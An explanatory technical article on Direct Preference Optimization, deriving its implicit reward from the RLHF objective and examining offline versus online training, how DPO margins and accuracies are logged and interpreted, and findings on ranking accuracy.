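# DPO's implicit reward margin and the limits of offline preference optimisation

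## Learning from preference pairs, with and without fresh samples

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to use such judgements. Developers use both methods late in training, after they have trained the model to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, fine-tuned it on example answers. They turn to comparisons partly because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. RLHF trains a second network to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO needs no scoring network, and the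 language model doesn't generate any responses during training.

### Policies, pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

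Most theory in this area treats a complete response as a single action and the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over such actions. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) notes that the set of possible responses is finite but combinatorially large. Individual probabilities are therefore tiny. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which is why everyone works with logarithms (here about −139). Because there are so many possible responses, any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those a policy could write.

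A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected response suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it.

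The label on such a pair is a single bit, and it carries no information about how much better the chosen response is. To get from bits to a numerical reward, both RLHF and DPO usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a reward r and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to choose either one. If the rewards differ by 1, annotators choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

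Giving each response a single reward is a crude model of people because it rules out cyclic preferences, which groups can produce even when no individual does. Zeng and colleagues construct a case with three annotators, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. The pooled data favour the first answer over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each by two to one, and no assignment of rewards fits these preferences. RLHF in its usual form and DPO both assume a single reward per response, so this assumption cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

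### The two-stage method

RLHF starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

In the first stage, developers fit an explicit reward model to the preference pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the pairs, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry model.

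The second stage holds the reward model fixed and trains the policy to maximise the regularised objective

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π itself produces. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging that price. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was trained, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

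Ordinary gradient descent isn't enough here because generating text involves sampling discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning usually gets around this by giving each sampled response the score r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) and making high-scoring samples more probable. The average of this score over the policy's own samples is J.

Most early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. PPO samples a batch of responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. Another network, the critic, estimates at each token the score to expect from there on. The difference between the outcome and this estimate, called the advantage, indicates whether the token turned out better or worse than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. It can take several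 update steps on one batch, so the policy drifts a little from the version that generated the responses. To correct for this, PPO weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, which removes any benefit from moving the ratio further. After a few steps, it discards the batch and samples another.

### Why the KL term needs samples from the trained policy

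The KL divergence in J is the reverse KL:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y drawn from π.

The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over responses drawn from π_ref. (Zeng and colleagues instead call KL(π‖π_ref) "forward".) Song and colleagues point out that a fixed set of reference samples is enough to estimate the forward KL, while the reverse KL requires samples from the policy being trained.

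Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives some odd response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that training has raised this to 1 in 10. The response then contributes 0.1 × ln(1000), or about 0.69, to the reverse KL, which is a lot. Ten draws from the trained policy will include it once on average, but a thousand draws from the reference policy will miss it nine times out of ten, and an estimate based on those draws won't reflect the change. One could in principle reweight the reference samples to match the trained policy, but the estimate would then depend on a response that almost never appears and carries a weight of 1,000 when it does. If the reference policy gives the response a probability of zero, the reverse KL is infinite and reweighting fails.

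The same change barely affects the forward KL, since this response contributes only about −0.0007 to it. So the two divergences are poor substitutes for each other when a policy has started to write things that the reference policy would not, which is the situation that worries people.

### What DPO leaves out

DPO relies on an algebraic link between a reward function and the policy that maximises J for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues use this link to write the Bradley-Terry loss directly in terms of the policy's own probabilities. One round of training on the preference pairs, much like ordinary classifier training, then replaces both stages. DPO has no separate reward network and doesn't sample responses during training; it only computes the probabilities of responses already in the dataset. The loss still contains β, but no step of DPO measures the reverse KL.

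This tradeoff was very attractive in 2023. A PPO run may hold four networks (the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic) and must keep generating text, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that computing the reference probabilities once in advance can halve peak memory. DPO also has a statistical advantage. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods like DPO can compute the loss gradient for each pair exactly, whereas RLHF has to estimate its gradient from random samples and usually trains a value function to reduce the noise.

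Early results encouraged people to adopt DPO. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those models are small by later standards, and the results left open how the two methods would compare in other settings. Lambert recounts that adoption came after a short delay, while practitioners worked out that DPO needs surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β used it in October 2023, and Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B later used DPO or a variant. He thinks DPO's largest effect was to let many more people experiment with this phase of training.

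### Offline or online, implicit or explicit

PPO and DPO differ both in whether the reward is explicit or implicit and in whether training is online or offline, and these two differences are easy to conflate. For example, *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists RLHF as explicit and online and DPO as implicit and offline in its comparison table. That is right for the two standard methods, but the properties need not come in those pairs.

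Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while online training samples new ones as it proceeds. These new responses are on-policy when the current policy generates them. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes DPO as offline reinforcement learning without exploration, in contrast to PPO, which explores new responses using the reward model as a proxy for the environment.

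Offline data also become off-policy, even when the reference policy generates the pairs, as in the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline. The data match the policy at the first step but not after one update, as Guo and colleagues stress, and the mismatch grows from there. In practice it is often large from the start, because developers reuse public datasets generated by other models. Guo and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 Large, which assigned clearly lower probability to text from a different model, PaLM 2 S, than to its own responses.

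Methods also differ in how they represent the reward. An explicit reward model is a network that outputs a score, whereas DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) emphasise that both kinds of reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in whether the reward comes from a linear layer on the hidden representation or from the probability of the response.

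Variants of DPO fall between the standard offline and online methods. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) order them by a single parameter, s, the number of training updates between weight refreshes for the model that generates responses. DPO is offline when s is infinite, because all responses are generated before training, and fully online when s = 1, because every update uses responses from the current policy. Lanchantin and colleagues also tested values of 5, 10 and 100.

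Iterative DPO is a coarser version of the same idea. It trains on a full dataset, generates a new one with the resulting policy, and repeats. Guo and colleagues list it as on-policy with online feedback, but *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) classifies such batched methods in a footnote as, strictly speaking, only partially online. The second label seems more accurate, since the policy changes within each round while the data stay fixed.

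Fresh responses need new labels, which an explicit reward model can supply. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a form of iterative DPO that begins by fitting an explicit preference model to the offline pairs. For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues use a reward model to score several responses, then pair the best with the worst. Guo and colleagues instead prompt a large language model to pick the better of two responses at each step.

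| Method | Source of responses | Source of labels or scores | Reward in the policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed set from before training | Usually human or AI annotators, before training | Implicit |
| Iterative DPO | New set each round, from the latest policy | Typically an explicit reward model | Implicit |
| Fully online DPO | New responses at every update, from the current policy | An explicit reward model or a language model as annotator | Implicit |
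| PPO | New batch every few updates, from the current policy | An explicit reward model | Explicit |

Even the first row has exceptions. In Lanchantin and colleagues' offline DPO runs on open-ended prompts, the labels come from the same explicit reward model as in the online runs. Comparing DPO with PPO is therefore a poor way to find out which ingredient matters, and experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. Razin and colleagues vary the form of the reward and hold the data fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, hold the loss fixed and vary the data. They train with IPO, a close relative of the DPO loss, once on a fixed dataset and once on the policy's own samples.

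Tang and colleagues themselves note that it is not obvious why online training should help in that second comparison. In most reinforcement learning, an online learner has access to the true reward, so fresh interaction helps. In RLHF, people have usually finished giving judgements by the time the policy starts sampling. The reward model that scores the new responses learned from the same pairs that offline DPO trains on, and it has to score text from a policy that did not write those pairs. Online training of this kind therefore adds samples but no new human judgement.

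### Two questions

DPO training pushes up the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin involves only the two responses in each pair, while J is an average over everything the policy might write, so a rising margin may not mean that J is rising. Lanchantin and colleagues remark that DPO has no theoretical guarantee connecting a fall in its loss to a rise in expected reward.

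We still need to settle what we can infer about the policy from a growing margin, and what guarantee a method loses when it never draws fresh samples from the policy it is training.

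## How the implicit reward is derived from the log-ratio

Both questions depend on the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula by solving the second stage of RLHF analytically and rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. Lambert's *Lecture 6* works through the same algebra line by line.

### The policy that maximises J

J is an average over prompts. If the policy can be any distribution at each prompt, one can maximise J for each prompt separately. For a single prompt x,

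J(π) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

Taking out a factor of −β and writing r/β as log exp(r/β) puts everything inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all responses don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum fixes this. The sum is the partition function Z(x), and the division gives a proper distribution π*:

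Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The old denominator equals Z(x) π*(y|x). Since log Z(x) is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

Only the KL term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality). So π* is the unique maximiser of J, and the maximum value of J at this prompt is β log Z(x).

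The optimal policy therefore multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference gives a response zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. When one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7.4 if β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which applies the same formula to image generators, warns that a small β reduces diversity and makes training more prone to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the reward.

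Rafailov and colleagues cite several uses of this formula from before DPO. The formula was hard to apply because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ responses of 200 tokens.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

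The intractable Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

This expresses annotators' preferences through the optimal policy, with no reward function in sight. DPO puts the policy it is training, π_θ, in place of π* and maximises the likelihood of the observed labels. The loss is

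L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))],

where the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. This is the reward-model loss with the log-ratio in place of the network's score. Rafailov and colleagues show that Z(x) also cancels when annotators rank several responses instead of two, under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings.

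Minimising this loss can recover π*. With unlimited labels from annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one, which requires the difference in implicit reward to equal the difference in true reward. If this holds for all pairs of responses, π_θ/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Because probabilities sum to 1, π_θ must then equal π*.

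### Three responses worked through

Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β is 0.5.

| Response | π_ref | True reward r | π_ref × exp(r/β) | π* | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 3.69 | 0.248 | −0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.020 | −1.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 10.92 | 0.732 | 0.65 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 14.91, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. Every implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z = 0.5 × ln 14.91 ≈ 1.35. The differences between rewards are unchanged, with A still 1 above B and C still 1 above A, so the implicit rewards predict the same preferences as the true rewards.

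J is also 1.35 under π*. For the reference policy, J is 0.90, its average reward, because its KL penalty is zero. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 0.80, so its J is 1.20.

Annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, but A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.248 at the exact optimum. This follows from the formula for π*, which raises a response's probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x). Here β log Z(x) is 1.35, and A's reward is only 1. The lost probability goes to C, which isn't part of the comparison between A and B. B's probability falls even further, by a factor of about 15, so the odds of A against B rise from 1.7:1 to about 12:1.

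The threshold depends on β as well as on the rewards. At β = 5, the threshold drops to 0.95 and A's probability rises slightly, to 0.505. As β increases further, the threshold approaches 0.9, the reference policy's average reward. As β approaches zero, the threshold rises towards 2, the highest reward, and in that limit every response except C loses probability.

### Which reward DPO recovers

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x). The constant offset of 1.35 is one such difference. This relation divides all reward functions into classes, and adding 10 to all three rewards in the example gives another member of the same class.

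Two lemmas explain why the classes matter. The first is that such a shift leaves Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged, and the second is that it leaves the optimal policy under J unchanged. For example, adding 10 to the rewards multiplies Z and every entry in the fourth column by e²⁰, so π* stays the same. The labels therefore cannot identify one reward within a class, but any reward in the class is enough to find the optimal policy.

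Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't exclude any class of equivalent rewards, meaning rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt. If β > 0 and the reference policy gives every response some probability, each class contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class, where Z(x) is the normalising constant for that reward, gives this form. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward. If two rewards in a class had this form, with policies π and π′, they would differ by some f(x), so π′ would equal π × exp(f(x)/β). Both policies' probabilities sum to 1, so f(x) must be zero and the two rewards are the same.

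DPO thus picks out one reward per class, the one for which Z(x) = 1. Since β log Z(x) is the highest attainable J on a prompt, this reward can be read as the true reward minus the J that the best policy achieves there. Rafailov and colleagues note that subtracting this term in reinforcement learning reduces the noise in the gradient without changing the optimum. PPO has to estimate a similar term with a value network, but the log-ratio already includes the subtraction.

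The same subtraction makes implicit rewards incomparable across prompts. Suppose a second prompt has two responses, D and E, with true rewards of −1 and −3, and the reference gives them equal probability. At β = 0.5, D's implicit reward is 0.34, which is higher than A's −0.35 on the first prompt, although D's true reward is lower by 2. D's implicit reward is higher because D is the better of two bad responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how far reward models can be trusted, accordingly treats Z(x) as ignorable only in comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

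An explicit reward model is also trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its loss doesn't constrain the offset between prompts either. Developers often shift its scores to average zero, which is also a convention.

### What the frozen reference does

A response has an implicit reward of zero when the policy gives it the same probability as the reference policy does, which is true of every response at the start of training. A negative implicit reward means only that the response has become less likely than it was under the reference policy, as A has in the example.

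The reference also separates what preference training has changed from what was already there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that a preference loss without the reference term could give credit to responses simply because the base model already found them likely. The formula for π* shows how the two parts combine:

log(π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x)) = log(π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)) + (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β.

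The reference model in the example makes A 2.5 times as likely as C. C's reward advantage of 1 multiplies its odds against A by 7.4, so C ends up about three times as likely as A. At β = 5, the same advantage multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and A remains about twice as likely as C even though annotators prefer C.

Any error in the reference probability changes the reward, because the reference is inside the logarithm. Scoring a trained policy against the wrong reference adds β times the log of the ratio of the right reference probability to the wrong one. Small errors can accumulate. If the wrong reference's probability is 1% too low on each of 200 tokens, its probability for the whole response is too low by a factor of about 7, which raises the reward by about 1 at β = 0.5, as much as the whole difference between A and B.

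Sometimes the reference model isn't available because the developer has released only the final model. *Reward Auditor* then sets π_ref(y|x) to 1, which leaves β log π(y|x) as the reward. In the example at β = 0.5, this puts A ahead of B by 1.26 and C ahead of A by 0.54, where both true differences are 1. The order is still correct, but at β = 5 A would outscore C.

If the reference used in training is poor, the trained policy inherits its errors. The loss still pushes differences in implicit reward towards the differences in true reward r, but implicit reward is defined relative to the reference, so the optimal policy is proportional to the reference multiplied by exp(r/β). If the reference gives a good response a tenth of the probability it should have, relative to the alternatives, the trained policy keeps that tenfold reduction. At β = 0.5, the response would need an extra 1.15 of reward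 to offset it.

The algebra doesn't require the reference model to have generated the responses in the dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* makes this point about the reward loss, which needs only labelled pairs. In practice, Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that generated the pairs, if it is available. Otherwise, they recommend fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and freezing it as the reference, to reduce the mismatch with the true source. They did this in their dialogue experiments, fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which came from an unknown language model. This only partly fixes the mismatch, because a model fine-tuned on only the chosen responses will probably favour them more than the original source did.

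### The implicit reward token by token

The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its implicit reward is a sum:

β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = Σ_t β log(π(y_t|x, y_<t)/π_ref(y_t|x, y_<t)),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. The original derivation treats a response as one indivisible choice and gives these separate terms no meaning. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, supply one by treating each token as an action and the text so far as a state s_t. Let V*(s) be the highest value of the regularised objective still attainable from state s. Before the first token, this is β log Z(x). For the optimal policy they show that

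β log(π*(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)) = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t).

The right-hand side is an advantage, the quantity that PPO estimates with its critic. It is the token's immediate reward, if any, plus the change in V*, the value the policy can still achieve. Summing the advantages over a whole response cancels the intermediate V* terms and leaves the total reward minus V* at the start, which is the response-level formula.

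Suppose that, of the three responses, A and B begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". The reference then starts with "Yes" 80% of the time. Choosing "Yes" rules out C, which lowers the best attainable value from 1.35 to 0.80, so that token's implicit reward is −0.55. The token that completes A has a reward of 0.20, because it avoids B, and the token that completes B has a reward of −0.80. The totals are −0.35 for A and −1.35 for B, as before. The log-ratios therefore give each token its own reward, even though annotators judge only finished responses.

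Comparisons of whole responses can't distinguish a reward given at the last token from the same total spread across the tokens. The 2024 paper therefore widens the equivalence classes to include any such rearrangement, and shows that the log-ratio can still represent every class. The −0.55 on "Yes" reflects what is likely to follow the word under the optimal policy, and isn't evidence that annotators dislike the word itself.

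The paper's title refers to the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which gives the total future reward expected after an action. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model's logits form the optimal Q-function for some reward, using a version of the Q-function that includes the KL penalty. That reward may be strange, and preference training is supposed to make it match what people want.

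Their evidence that trained models behave this way is suggestive. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The per-token implicit rewards changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere. This result is qualitative and rests on a few examples. The theory also implies that searching for the most probable response under the optimal policy amounts to searching for the one with the best regularised reward. They tested this with beam search, which keeps several partial responses at once. Using five beams raised win rates by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge on 256 held-out prompts. With more beams, the summaries grew very long and win rates fell, which the paper takes as a sign of over-optimisation.

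DPO adds up the token terms before applying the logistic function, so its loss depends only on the totals. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai et al., 2026) moves the sum outside the logistic function, so each position contributes its own comparison. This is a stronger assumption about preferences, because it models every partial chosen response as competing with the partial rejected response of the same length, although annotators saw only the finished responses.

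The token-level view also shows that a DPO policy has to learn more than the reward, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished response. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the value of an early token depends on both the reward and how likely the reference policy is to produce each completion. If the reference completed "Yes" as A only 10% of the time, instead of 62.5%, the value after "Yes" would be 0.25 instead of 0.80, with the rewards unchanged.

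### When DPO and the two-stage method give the same policy

Given the same β and reference policy, the derivation makes DPO equivalent to RLHF under three conditions:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward per response.
2. The policy class, meaning the set of distributions that the network can represent, contains π*.
3. The implicit reward is accurate, up to a constant for each prompt, at every response and not only at those in the data.

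RLHF and DPO normally both rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption. RLHF needs it only to fit the reward model, since the second stage will optimise any score it is given. DPO needs it to cancel Z(x) when deriving its loss.

The first step of the derivation assumes a policy class in which π can be any distribution at each prompt. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a class tabular, because it is equivalent to a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. Oi and colleagues prove that a model that generates text token by token can still represent every reward class if it can choose its next-token probabilities freely. A real network can't choose them freely, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

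Gopalan and colleagues show that the policies in a class define a set of implicit rewards, and that DPO with unlimited data finds the reward in that set whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data. If the set contains the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO returns the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the policy it returns depends on which pairs the dataset compares most often. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF reach the same value of J if the policy class contains π* and the reward model's class contains the true reward. DPO can outperform RLHF when only the second condition fails.

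Accuracy at every response depends on the data as well as the network. If the dataset compared only A with B, the loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities and leave C's probability free. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that β sets the KL distance in DPO because training steps towards the exact solution for that β. This holds only if training reaches that solution. In the example, the distance at β = 0.5 is 0.72 for π*, but it can differ for other policies.

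*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues for a further condition, that the reference must not favour the rejected response so strongly that π* still gives it the higher probability. The case of A and C at β = 5 violates this, and the paper concludes that the two methods then optimise different objectives. The standard derivation doesn't support that conclusion. DPO compares log-ratios to the reference, and in that case C's implicit reward is 1.05 and A's is 0.05. The difference of 1 matches the true reward difference, so π* still minimises the DPO loss when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proposed condition only determines whether the optimal policy will produce the preferred response more often than the rejected one.

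## What the chosen-versus-rejected margin measures

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the margin. Grouping the policy's probabilities together and the reference's probabilities together gives

margin = β × [(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − (log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x))].

Each inner bracket is a log-odds gap, the logarithm of how many times more likely the chosen response is than the rejected one. The margin is therefore β times the change in this gap from the reference policy to the trained policy. Lambert's sample code computes the gap for each model, subtracts the reference's gap from the policy's, and multiplies the result by β.

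Training normally starts from the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero and the loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 corresponds to the 22,000-fold change in odds calculated earlier, but the change per token is small. If both responses have 200 tokens, it is enough to raise the probability of every chosen token by 2.5% and lower that of every rejected token by 2.5%.

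### How training libraries log it

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for DPO in the open-source training library TRL, lists these quantities among those that the library records during training:

| Logged name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| rewards/chosen | Average implicit reward of the chosen responses |
| rewards/rejected | Average implicit reward of the rejected responses |
| rewards/margins | Average margin |
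| rewards/accuracies | Share of pairs with a positive margin |
| logps/chosen, logps/rejected | Average log-probabilities under the policy, without β or the reference |

By default, β is 0.1 and the reference is the model before DPO. The library can also blend the current policy into the reference every 512 steps. Each blend usually lowers the logged margin, even though it doesn't change the policy.

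Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to misread. It is the share of pairs in which the chosen response's probability, relative to the rejected one's, is higher than it was under the reference policy. The rejected response can still be the more likely of the two. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a documentation page from an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, loosely describes accuracy as "how often the model prefers the chosen response". A longer guide from Thinking Machines describes it more exactly as the accuracy of the implicit reward model.

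That guide also prints a sample log from early in training. The chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward 0.0322, a difference of 0.0215, but the logged margin is 0.0021, a tenth of that. The logged margin seems to have been multiplied by β = 0.1 twice, which is why it's useful to check how a library applies β. The loss confirms that 0.0215 is the real margin. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin. An average margin of 0.0021 would require a loss of at least 0.692, but the log shows 0.684.

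An average margin can also hide a lot of variation. If half the pairs have a margin of 5 and the other half −3, the average is 1, but the accuracy is only 50% and the loss is 1.53. If every pair has a margin of 1, the accuracy is 100% and the loss is 0.31.

### The margin as a prediction

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(margin) is the probability that the chosen response wins, according to the implicit reward. A margin of 0 is a coin toss, 1 means 73% and 5 means 99.3%. One can therefore ask of any margin whether it is the right size. If a share p of people prefer the chosen response, the correct margin is log(p/(1 − p)):

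| Share who prefer the chosen response | Correct margin |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

A margin above the correct value is overconfident. Suppose that 73% of people prefer the chosen response, and that we score the model on labels from new annotators, 27% of whom will pick the other one. The expected loss is lowest at a margin of 1, where it is 0.58. At a margin of 5 it is 1.35, nearly twice the loss of a model that has learned no preference and gives each response a 50% chance. The loss is worse than that model's at any margin above about 2.2.

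Training data rarely show when the margin is too large. Chen, Malladi and colleagues note that most preference datasets either use a single rater or release only the majority verdict (*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, 2024). A pair that 73% of people would order one way then looks the same as a pair on which everyone agrees, so the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows past the correct value.

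Calibration can be checked on labelled pairs that the model hasn't trained on, by comparing the difference in implicit reward with how often annotators prefer the higher-reward response. If the model is calibrated, they should prefer it about 73% of the time among pairs whose rewards differ by about 1. Accuracy can't replace this check because it ignores the size of the margin. Its maximum is also below 100% when annotators disagree. If every pair splits them 73 to 27, a perfect model will match only 73% of fresh single labels.

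Very large margins can be recognised as unjustified even without such a check. In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user reports chosen rewards of up to 15 and rejected rewards down to −35. If those extremes occurred together, the margin was about 50, which implies odds of about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 that the chosen response is preferred, higher than any realistic number of annotators could justify.

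### A positive margin with the rejected response still ahead

The margin measures a change from the reference model, so its sign doesn't determine which response the policy is more likely to write. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected response is 100 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, a log-odds gap of −4.61. A margin of 0.4 means the gap has risen by 4, to −0.61. The library counts this pair as correct, but the rejected response is still about 1.8 times as likely as the chosen one. The chosen response becomes more likely only when the margin exceeds 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46.

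Chen and colleagues state the same threshold in terms of the loss. If the reference model assigns the rejected response eᶜ times the probability of the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In this example the threshold is 0.49, and the loss starts at 0.69.

A policy can fall below the threshold even when it has been trained enough. Chen and colleagues also rewrite the formula for the optimal policy in terms of α, the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds by [α/(1 − α)]^(1/β).

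If α is 60%, that factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. This is less than the handicap of 100, so the rejected response is still 1.7 times as likely as the chosen one at the exact optimum. If α is 73%, the factor is about 22,000 and the chosen response is about 220 times as likely as the rejected one. The two are equally likely when α is 61%. Below that, the policy that maximises J keeps the wrong order because the preference is too weak to outweigh the penalty for departing from the reference.

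Whole responses often differ in probability by far more than a factor of 100, partly because they differ in length. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so 20 extra tokens with a probability of one half each make it about a million times less likely. Unlike a direct comparison of the two responses' probabilities, the margin largely cancels this effect, because the extra tokens lower the reference model's probability too.

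### Ranking accuracy in trained models

Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They distinguish it from reward accuracy, which DPO libraries log, and consider it more important in practice because developers sample from π, not π/π_ref. They don't propose ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

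"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. On AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, accuracy was between 40% and 42%, worse than guessing, for four 7-billion-parameter models: Zephyr and Tülu 2 (both trained with DPO), Gemma Instruct and Llama 2 Chat. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which probably explains part of this, and dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised accuracy to 53% or 54%. Low ranking accuracy isn't unique to DPO, since Llama 2 Chat was trained with RLHF.

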